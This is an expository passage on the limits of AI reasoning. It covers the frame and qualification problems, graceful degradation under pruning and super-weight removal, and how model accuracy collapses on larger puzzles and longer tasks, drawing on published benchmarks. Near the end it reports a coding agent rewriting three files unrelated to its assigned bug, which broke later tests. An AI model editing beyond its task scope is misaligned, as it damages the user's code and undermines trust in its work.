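- The axioms include indirect effects. If a spoon is in a cup, the axiom for the spoon's position has to mention moving the cup.

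Treating cholera violates the assumption that actions happen one at a time, since the patient is losing fluid while the antibiotic kills the bacteria. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy called finding a convenient formalism for such concurrent events a major unsolved problem of AI. Later work extended the logical methods to harder cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved".

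Reiter's method does not solve the qualification problem. It also needs a statement of when each action is possible, and the program treats that statement as complete. If the programmer forgot to rule out a potato in the tailpipe, the axioms will imply that the car starts even when one is there.

### Deciding what is relevant

Philosophers took the frame problem to be about more than logical notation. Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* describes a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery without working out that the bomb, which is also on the wagon, will come with it. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still deducing irrelevant ones, such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences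 into relevant and irrelevant ones, but it spends so long identifying the ones to ignore that it never acts.

A reasoner needs a way to consider only what matters without first checking everything to see whether it matters. The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, most symbolic programs use what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to change the facts an action is known to affect and leave the rest alone. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates its record of where the cup is and what the cupboard contains. It doesn't check whether the cup holds a spoon, so if there is one, the robot may later search the cupboard for it.

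One reply is to write rules for what is relevant in each context. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, argued that this leads to a regress, because the program must use relevant features to recognise the context, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. Another reply is that people also miss consequences, as novice chess players do, so a program should be allowed to stop checking for them early. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain where to stop. He also thought that no boundary could be fixed in advance, since anything might turn out to matter. Fast retrieval doesn't help much either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody must first realise that the two are worth looking up together.

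Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes these objections as "merely superficially related" to the original difficulty. He is right that the problems are different, and Reiter's axioms show how different they are. The axioms specify exactly which actions affect a fact, but only because a programmer has already chosen the facts, the actions and the connections between them. This is adequate for a warehouse with a fixed list of operations, but it doesn't explain how a reasoner could notice that something outside the list is relevant, which was Fodor's question.

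Fodor also argued that most actions leave most facts unchanged only if the facts are described in a sensible vocabulary. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. This effect is easy to write down in logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, but the logic doesn't supply a reason for leaving fridgeons out.

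### The four failures

A missing precondition produces failure without warning. If the rule for starting a car doesn't require a clear tailpipe, the program will produce the same proof that turning the key starts the engine whether or not a potato is blocking the tailpipe. No step in the proof is uncertain, so the program can't report low confidence. Circumscription adds to this danger because it lets the program infer that there is no obstacle from a lack of information about one.

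The frame problem mainly creates extra work, as it did for Dennett's second robot. Programmers can avoid this work with a default that facts persist, but the system then sometimes wrongly concludes, for example, that the spoon is still in the cupboard. That error is also silent, but it is easier to prevent, because a programmer who knows about spoons and cups can write the missing effect into an axiom.

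Missing preconditions can also cause poor transfer to new distributions. If nothing else goes wrong, a boat rule that ignores leaks is right 98% of the time on a lake where one boat in fifty leaks, and 50% of the time in a harbour where half the boats leak. Accuracy falls linearly as the share of leaking boats rises, so the qualification problem alone does not imply a sharp competence boundary. It also doesn't generally make a system sensitive to irrelevant changes, since reordering logical axioms doesn't affect what follows from them. Default reasoning can still introduce this sensitivity, as the wait in the Yale shooting problem shows.

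### Whether learned systems escape

Nobody writes frame axioms for a neural network, so the count of 10,000 statements has no direct counterpart. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that the logical frame problem doesn't arise in the daily work of robotics researchers who have abandoned symbolic representation. Language models are also trained on a vast amount of text about boats, cars and telephones, much of it about things going wrong, so they may identify obstacles that no programmer would have listed.

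The opposing argument is that unstated conditions return as assumptions the model inherits from its data. If people usually write about walking to nearby places and driving to distant ones, a model may learn to choose by distance even when the choice should depend on something else. *ProRAC* (2025) reports related errors in language models reasoning about sequences of actions. The models overlooked indirect effects, failed to recognise that an action's preconditions were already satisfied, and invented extra preconditions. The paper connects these errors to the frame and qualification problems.

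In February 2026, a question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash a car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) presents the question as a modern case of the frame problem, but it also involves the qualification problem. Washing the car requires the car to be at the car wash, and walking there leaves the car where it was. Anybody would list this precondition, unlike the absence of a potato in the tailpipe, so the question tests whether a model uses a condition it presumably knows, not whether it can foresee an obscure one.

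A logical program can easily answer the car wash question. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) writes out the relevant axioms and chains backwards from the goal, as MYCIN did. Only a car wash can wash the car, the two must be in the same place, and the car is currently with its owner, so any plan must move the car, however far away the car wash is. If a camera identifies the object as a car with only 90% confidence, that uncertainty carries through to the conclusion, so the program degrades gracefully with noise. But someone had to supply those axioms, and a question about a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill a prescription would need others.

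Li and colleagues examined how seven openly available language models decide whether to walk or drive to a car wash. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the probabilities the models gave to "walk" and "drive". The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. If that need had governed the decision, "drive" would have won at every distance. Six models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh answered correctly because it had only a weak preference for walking anywhere.

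The six models also gave the wrong answer high probability. Their average odds in favour of walking ranged from about nine to one to about a million to one, so a user who saw these probabilities would have had no warning of the error. In this experiment, though, Li and colleagues made the models answer without writing out any reasoning.

They then gave ten models, with their usual reasoning settings, 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one version of each pair, a hidden condition rules out the easy option. In the other, a small edit removes the condition, for example by replacing a couch too heavy to carry with a lamp. A model that takes the condition into account should choose the cautious option, such as driving, only in the first version. The table shows how often four of the models and the human raters chose the cautious option in each version.

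| | Cautious option when the condition applies | Cautious option when it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but in almost a fifth of its answers it also applied conditions that were absent. This is the dunce's mistake of worrying about leaks nobody has mentioned. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro outperformed the raters, and only slightly, though the comparison favours the raters because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed. Conditions like the one in the car-wash question remained the hardest. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose driving only 46%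 of the time on average.

These results cover the behaviour of models as of July 2026, not the computation behind it. Still, they are evidence against the view that learning from text solves the qualification problem. The best models handle most familiar conditions about as well as people do, so the problem is smaller for them than it was for programs that knew only what someone had typed in. However, the pairs test conditions that human raters readily recognise, so they do not show how models handle conditions that hardly anyone would think of, such as a potato in the tailpipe.

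Prompts that make a model reason more carefully can help, but the gains have not been reliable. Jo raised one model's success on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% with a structured prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, reports that such a prompt scored 100% when it was ten lines long, but between 0% and 30% inside a 60-line prompt of the kind companies use in products. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. It became no better at noticing conditions that applied, and it treated absent conditions as if they applied about five percentage points more often.

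## Graceful degradation in neural networks

Engineers say that a machine degrades gracefully if it loses only some of its performance when one part fails, as when an airliner flies on with one engine out. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work that helped revive neural networks, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) presented graceful degradation as an advantage of networks over conventional programs. A program may fail completely if a single instruction stops working. They argued that no mental process in the brain depends on a single neuron, and that the brain's performance declines gradually as a disease such as Alzheimer's destroys more of it.

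People now use "graceful degradation" to mean three different things: that a network tolerates damage to its parts, noise in its input, or tasks that are unfamiliar or unusually hard. Overcoming the knowledge cliff would require tolerating unfamiliar tasks. MYCIN gave its bad advice on cholera even though all its rules were intact and the physician had typed the right organism.

### Spreading a memory over many connections

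A network stores what it has learned in the weights, or strengths, of its connections. In a local representation, a separate unit stands for each item the network has learned. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns.

Rumelhart and McClelland illustrate graceful degradation with a network that links the look of an object to its smell, using four input units and four output units. The look of a rose is the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) and its smell is (−1, −1, 1, 1). Each weight is a quarter of the product of the activities of the two units it connects, and each output unit adds up the inputs multiplied by their weights. The first output unit receives four contributions of −0.25, which add up to −1, the correct value. If one input unit fails, the total is −0.75, and if noise reverses that input instead, the total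 is −0.5. Both totals are weaker than the correct value but have the right sign.

The same 16 connections can also store a grilled steak with the look (−1, 1, −1, 1) and the smell (−1, 1, 1, −1). When its weights are added to those for the rose, the network still reproduces both smells exactly. Without the third input unit, the rose produces (−0.5, −1, 0.5, 1) and the steak produces (−0.5, 1, 0.5, −1). Both outputs are weaker, but every sign is correct. A network with one unit for the rose and another for the steak would lose one of the objects completely if either unit failed.

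A network can tolerate noise without distributed storage. Another model in the book represents the members of two fictional gangs, with a separate unit for each person. Given a description that contains a mistake, it still finds the right person, unless the mistake makes the description fit somebody else better. But deleting the unit for one member, Lance, would erase the network's memory of him.

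### How fast performance falls

The rose and the steak don't interfere with each other because their patterns were chosen to be independent. In a network with many memories, each connection also carries some interference from the others. Suppose that n connections reach an output unit, and that each adds s to the correct signal plus a random disturbance with standard deviation σ. The signals add up, while the disturbances partly cancel, so

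signal-to-noise ratio = ns / (σ√n) = (s/σ)√n

Deleting a fraction f of the connections multiplies the signal by (1 − f) and the interference by √(1 − f), which multiplies the signal-to-interference ratio by √(1 − f). Deleting half the connections therefore leaves about 71% of the original ratio.

Rumelhart and McClelland's book derives the same square-root law for a network whose units are either on or off. It measures performance by d′, the gap between the average input to units that should be on and to units that should be off, in standard deviations. If the interference follows a normal distribution and each unit's threshold lies midway between the two averages, a network that starts with a d′ of 5 declines as follows:

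| Connections lost | d′ | Units in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0.6% |
| A quarter | 4.3 | 1.5% |
| Half | 3.5 | 3.9% |
| Three quarters | 2.5 | 10.6% |
| Nine tenths | 1.6 | 21% |

The decline is this gentle only if the threshold adjusts to the weaker signal. If a unit needs half of the original signal to switch on, losing half the connections brings the average signal down to the threshold, and about half the units that should be on stay off. The rose network avoids this problem because only the sign of its output matters.

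The network also needs spare capacity, because if it already holds as many memories as its required accuracy allows, any damage will take it below that accuracy. To have a d′ of 5 after losing half its connections, it must start with a d′ of about 7.1, which needs twice as many connections as a d′ of 5 requires. Graceful degradation therefore comes from redundancy, and distributed storage is one way to get it. MYCIN also had some redundancy, since its overlapping rules let it work when facts were missing.

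### Lesions in small networks

Psychologists have modelled brain injury by training a network on a human skill, damaging it, and comparing its errors with those of patients. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) describes one of the first such studies, in which Hinton and Shallice took a network that had learned to read and cut connections, removed units or added noise to the units' activity. The network then made errors like those of people with acquired dyslexia.

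Guest and colleagues tested whether the type of damage matters. In a network that performs routine sequences of actions, they cut connections, removed units, added noise to the weights, added noise to the activity, and scaled down all the weights. All except scaling had equivalent effects. They also used four of these methods, all except noise in the activity, on a network that names objects, where the effects depended on what the network had learned. With one set of training examples, cutting connections impaired naming in general, while noisy weights harmed the naming of animals more than that of artefacts. With another set, cutting connections harmed artefacts more.

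A smooth decline in average accuracy can hide a selective loss. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains how this happens in reading. When he gave a partly trained network extra practice on "dint", it got better at "tint", but extra practice on "pint" made it worse at "tint". Practice on one regular word helps with others because they need similar weights, and regular words survive more damage than exceptions do. Bullinaria compares this with a patient who, after brain damage, could read every regular word on a test but only 47% of the irregular ones. He also warns that in very small networks a single unit can act as a module, so removing it destroys one ability. The averaging that protects a distributed memory needs many units.

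### Pruned and compressed language models

Language models have billions of weights, and engineers routinely prune them, removing individual weights or whole layers, to make the models cheaper to run. The damage is often measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

Jaiswal and colleagues found in 2023 that they could delete the smallest 30–50% of a model's weights, without retraining it, and lose little performance, but that performance collapsed when they deleted more than a threshold amount. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, cite this result as "essential sparsity". This pattern differs from the steady decline of the square-root law, presumably because the smallest weights contribute least.

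Models also differ in how much pruning they tolerate. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that two of the more careful pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, left the perplexity of most models close to its original value. But Wanda raised Falcon 7B's perplexity from 19.9 to 85.7.

Removing whole layers is cruder. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) compares methods for choosing which layers to remove from LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text for two of these methods.

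| Layers removed | SLEB | Shortened-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 36.4 |
| 9 | 27.5 | 82.0 |
| 12 | 58.1 | 304.5 |

With either method, the damage grows slowly at first and then faster. Once twelve layers have been removed, the choice of layers makes a fivefold difference.

Retraining can restore much of the lost performance. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) describes models that were pruned and then trained to turn text into numerical summaries for uses such as search. Removing up to 30–40% of a model had little effect on performance, but performance fell sharply as the number of remaining weights dropped toward a billion. This is evidence of spare capacity, but it doesn't show how well a damaged model works before retraining.

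Low-precision storage, or quantization, keeps every weight but rounds it to one of a few levels. The rounding errors are small and spread over billions of weights, so by the 1986 argument they should mostly cancel. The exception is a group of weights that contains an outlier. Sixteen evenly spaced levels between −1 and 1 put every weight in that range within 0.07 of a level. If one weight in the group is 10, the levels must span −1 to 10, and the other weights can be off by as much as 0.37. Clipping the outlier to 1 would keep the levels close together, but some outliers are too important to clip.

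### Super weights

In Llama-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, one outlier weight matters more than thousands of others combined. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting this weight to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on seven tests more than keeping it and removing the 7,000 largest other weights.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
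|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

Without its super weight, the model wrote gibberish. Yu and colleagues found between one and six such weights in each of the models they list.

The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large value into an enormous one. Connections that skip over layers carry this value unchanged through the rest of the model, where it helps keep the model from choosing common words such as "the" over more meaningful ones. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its first choice was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous value by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also affect the model in other ways.

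Subramanian and colleagues reproduced the collapse in five models, using the weight locations that Yu and colleagues had published. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B cut its accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. In OLMo-7B, zeroing two weights cut accuracy only from 73.3% to 60.5%, although perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. A multiple-choice test can make severe damage look mild because the model only has to rank the given answers, not write one.

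In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights and saw almost no effect. They take this as a sign that not every model depends on super weights. This is weak evidence, because they chose the weights by size, and Llama-7B's super weight is not its largest weight. Yu and colleagues had instead looked for weights that produce enormous values when the model runs.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text through only a few of many sub-networks. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) zeroed candidate super weights in four of these models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. He suggests that the design prevents most models from relying on any one weight, but he did not test this. The study is small and was published on a company blog, and his search could have missed super weights in the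 other three models.

Super weights violate the square-root law's assumption that every connection carries a small and roughly equal share of the signal. They also make average accuracy misleading. If someone deletes a random 10% of the weights in a model with one super weight, the super weight survives nine times out of ten. Average accuracy over many damaged copies would decline smoothly as the deleted share grew, even if every copy either worked well or wrote gibberish. A test of graceful degradation should therefore report the spread between copies as well as the mean.

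### Unfamiliar and harder tasks

Lesion and pruning experiments test a network on the same questions before and after altering it. They therefore don't show whether networks avoid the knowledge cliff of expert systems, which failed abruptly when questions went beyond their rules. A network could lose half its connections with little effect on familiar questions and still fail abruptly on new ones.

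The 1986 book does address new cases, with an argument based on similarity. If a network with distributed representations learns that chimpanzees like onions, it also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas do, because the patterns of activity for the two animals overlap. Rumelhart and McClelland consider this one of the most interesting properties of such networks. It works well when similar things have similar answers, but can fail when they don't. "Pint" looks like "tint" but doesn't rhyme with it, and a plastic rose would make the smell network produce the scent of a real one at full strength.

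The gang model has the same weakness. When it has no stored occupation for Lance, it fills in "burglar" because the people most like him are burglars. Rumelhart and McClelland point out that this guess can be wrong. They also say that this kind of memory does not sharply distinguish recalling a fact from reconstructing a plausible one.

The square-root law describes how a correct stored answer fades as connections are lost, so it doesn't help with questions unlike anything in training, for which the network may have no correct answer stored. How steeply accuracy falls on these questions depends on how quickly their correct answers diverge from the answers to familiar questions. The same is true of harder tasks that need skills the network never learned.

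Deep neural networks tolerate diffuse damage, such as rounding errors in every weight or the loss of many unimportant weights, but not damage to a few critical weights. They can also average out random noise in their input, although typos still reduce the accuracy of recent language models, and changes designed to cause errors may not cancel out at all. Neither kind of tolerance is evidence that a network will degrade gracefully on unfamiliar or harder tasks.

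## How sharply accuracy falls as tasks get harder

Testing for a sharp competence boundary requires problems that get harder in small steps but otherwise stay the same. Puzzles work well because adding a disc or checker makes the same problem bigger, and they provide most of the evidence on current models. Exam questions are rarely suitable, since they differ from one another in many ways at once. In many puzzle tests, accuracy drops to almost nothing within a few sizes. The model may have reached the limit of a skill, but small errors that add up over a long solution can cause the same drop, and how steep it looks depends on how researchers plot the results.

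### Puzzles of increasing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles:

- In the *Tower of Hanoi*, the player moves a stack of n discs to another peg, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
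- In *Checkers Jumping*, n red and n blue checkers swap places along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In *River Crossing*, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- In *Blocks World*, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

A simulator checked every move. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to about 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt.

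In all the reasoning models, accuracy declined gradually as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero at a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. Versions of the same models without the long reasoning also collapsed, but on smaller puzzles. Near the collapse, the reasoning models began to write less, although most of their token budget was unused. For two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the solution algorithm in the prompt, but accuracy still collapsed at nearly the same size.

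The number of moves a puzzle takes does not predict whether a model will fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare in the models' training data.

### The token-limit objection

Lawsen (2025) objected in a published comment that the models may have run out of room to write their answers. The length of a Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles with each added disc, so even a model that understood the puzzle would fail once the list of moves exceeded its output limit. Lawsen also reported that the same models could write a short program that prints the whole solution.

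The first point is correct for the largest towers. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, estimate that each move takes about 12 tokens. A solution for 12 discs then needs about 49,000 tokens, which leaves little of the budget for reasoning, and one for 13 discs needs about 98,000. But the models began to fail at around eight discs, where the solution needs only about 3,000 tokens. The token limit cannot explain those failures, or the failures on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

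The second point shows that a model can have learned an algorithm and still fail to carry it out by hand. The boundary on this puzzle may not matter to someone whose model can run code. But tools don't remove every boundary. Even with tools, the models in BeyondBench made errors on its hard tasks, and GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by about 17% without them.

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, avoided exponentially long solutions. Their test, DeepRD, has 2,220 problems. Some list the links in a network and ask for a path between two points. Others state the same kind of network as facts, such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and ask for the next step in a proof. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to tell which first step is right, with each round moving one link further from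 the start. Lookahead ranges from 2 to 800.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek's R1 scored 96% on an older benchmark of network problems, which have many points but an average lookahead of less than 2. On DeepRD, both models' accuracy dropped abruptly at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200 for paths and 16 to 32 for proofs. Accuracy on paths fell to zero. On proofs with two possible first steps, it levelled off near 50%, which could be mistaken for partial success but is no better than guessing.

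Token limits did not cause these drops. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked why each response ended and found that the reasoning models rarely reached their limits. As in the puzzle experiments, the models tended to write less as the problems became very hard.

The models also failed on long chains of links with no branches, which involve no choices. They were almost always right when the prompt listed the links in the order of travel, so the difficulty lay in finding each link in a long, jumbled list. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 of R1's attempts in which it wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a link at some intermediate step, and everything after that was consistent with the mistake.

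How often a user would reach this boundary depends on the material. In a large network of facts drawn from Wikidata, the 99th percentile for lookahead is 100. In a collection of real mathematical proofs, the median lookahead is about 16, counting each line of a proof as one step.

### Tasks without a cliff

Accuracy declines gradually on some tasks and collapses on others. Srivastava and colleagues ran 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problem, excluding any whose shortest solution would exceed a model's output limit. Accuracy on arithmetic and sorting declined roughly in a straight line as the lists grew. It fell suddenly past a threshold on Sudoku and the N-Queens puzzle (placing chess queens so that none attacks another). Most of the openly available models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three to five discs but failed completely with six or more.

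On some tasks, increasing the size of the problem did little to reduce accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on colouring networks fell from 100% to 77% as the number of points rose from 12 to 40. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, its accuracy rose from 78% to 90% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words supply more constraints. Larger problems are therefore not always harder, and a flat accuracy curve may only mean that difficulty did not increase with size.

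The Sudoku result is weaker evidence of a cliff than the others. Models scored 80–90% on 4×4 grids, which have 16 cells, and under 10% on 9×9 grids, which have 81. Results at only two sizes can't show whether accuracy fell suddenly or gradually between them.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of experiment with nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025. They report high accuracy on small puzzles and then rapid drops, often of more than 50%, so the pattern persisted in the next generation of models. But they define the point of collapse as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest, so even a gradual decline would have a point of collapse.

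### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, that its errors are independent, and that it never corrects one. It then completes n steps without an error with probability

p^n

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task a model can complete with a given success rate s:

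H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Small improvements in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, this rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,930.

Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the same formula produces what looks like a cliff:

| Discs | Moves | Solved at 99.9% per move | Solved at 99.99% per move |
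|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 14 | 16,383 | 0% | 19% |

The model's skill doesn't change between 8 and 12 discs. It makes one error per thousand moves throughout, so scoring individual moves would give a flat line at 99.9%. Accuracy on whole solutions drops because a single error fails the whole solution and each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

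Whatever the per-step accuracy p, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 10% when the number of steps grows about 22-fold. In the Tower of Hanoi, that takes four or five extra discs. In Checkers Jumping, where the number of moves grows only with the square of the size, the same model, with 99.9% accuracy per move, would fall from 90% with 9 checkers of each colour to 10% with 47. Plotted against puzzle size, accuracy would therefore fall much more steeply in the Tower of Hanoi than in Checkers Jumping.

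Even a model that faithfully follows the Tower of Hanoi algorithm will collapse as discs are added if it slips once in a thousand moves. This undermines the common inference, proposed by Utsho and colleagues, that a model following an algorithm should decline gradually while one relying on pattern matching should collapse. Their own explanation of why the Tower of Hanoi is a demanding test includes the formula for how errors compound.

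Compounding does not explain all of the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five discs almost every time, but from eight discs upward nearly all the solutions it tried in its reasoning were wrong. If "almost every time" means 95%, constant step accuracy would give 66% with eight discs. The position of the first error doesn't fit a constant error rate either. Shojaee and colleagues found that the model made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, extra discs would add moves at the end without making the early ones less reliable.

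### Steps that become less reliable

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

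To find out why accuracy per step fell as the task went on, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Much larger models handled a long correct record almost perfectly, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Language models learn to continue a text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes.

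Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. The table shows the longest list that each of four models summed correctly at least 80% of the time, and the accuracy per step that the compounding formula would imply.

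| | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The first and last models differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point in accuracy per step, but GPT-5 can sum a list 18 times as long. The models are from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work, so the figures help compare models but don't predict how long a real task they can do.

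Sinha and colleagues conclude that when models fail at long tasks, the cause is mostly errors in execution rather than in reasoning. This fits the finding that giving models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, since a model that already knows what to do gains little from being told. But it does not explain why some steps fail more than others.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt that contained only the current position, so that earlier mistakes could not influence the model through its own text. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few when there were 12 or more checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 of each colour.

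Asking several times and taking the most common answer corrects random slips, but not a move that the model usually gets wrong. With this voting, o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping 76% of the time with 11 checkers of each colour and 16% of the time with 12. The solution grew only from 143 moves to 168, so compounding errors would have lowered accuracy to about 72%. This is better evidence for a sharp boundary than the Tower of Hanoi results, because neither the length of the solution nor the choice of axis can explain the drop.

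The hard moves differed between models, so they don't seem to be inherently hard. Pushkin and Abbé also found that o4-mini often got these moves right when it predicted eight moves ahead instead of one, apparently because a wrong move led to a visible contradiction. By combining such predictions, they got o4-mini to solve puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour.

### What remains after compounding

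Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to measure how much of a failure on long tasks compounding leaves unexplained. The tester divides a task into stages that can be checked separately and starts the system at each stage with all the earlier ones correctly completed. Multiplying the success rates gives an expected rate for the whole task, which the tester compares with the rate when the system works from start to finish alone. The *horizon residual* is

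Γ = ln(expected success / observed success)

An agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time has an expected success rate of 0.8⁴, or 41%, on all four. If it actually completes all four 10% of the time, the residual is 1.41, and something beyond compounding has cut its success to a quarter of the expected rate. A residual of zero means compounding accounts for the whole decline, and a negative one means the system does better than expected, perhaps by recovering from errors. Peng and colleagues stress that a positive residual shows a mismatch without identifying its cause. The residual also depends on how the tester divides the task.

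*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (both 2026), on 100 chains of three to five related bugs from 54 software projects. The agent started each bug either with the official fixes for the earlier bugs in the chain already in place, or with the code as its own earlier fixes had left it.

| | From official fixes | From the agent's own fixes |
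|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| Chains with every bug fixed | 20.0% | 17.0% |

The first row compares success on single bugs, so compounding cannot produce the large effect it shows. In one chain, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. According to Peng and colleagues, 318 of 663 later failures in the basic set-up were on bugs that the same system could fix from a clean start.

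The residual in the second row is only 0.16. It compares the observed 17.0% with 20.0%, the share of chains in which every separate attempt from a clean start succeeded, so the 20.0% already includes compounding. The residual is probably small because a bad fix mostly harms later repairs, and by then the chain has already failed. An agent that has done everything right so far seems to do nearly as well on the next bug as it would from a clean start. Inherited errors therefore greatly reduce the number of bugs repaired but have much less effect on whether a whole chain succeeds. These chains are too short to show what happens over dozens of repairs.

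### Time horizons and mixed tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, mostly in software, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Extrapolating from these figures with the logistic curve from the first section, and using the logarithm of task length as the difficulty, suggests that success would fall to 20% at about 52 hours.

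This decline is very slow. Tasks would have to become about 1,800 times as long for accuracy to fall from 90% to 10%, compared with 22 times under pure compounding. But the curve averages over many kinds of task, so the model may still have sharp boundaries.

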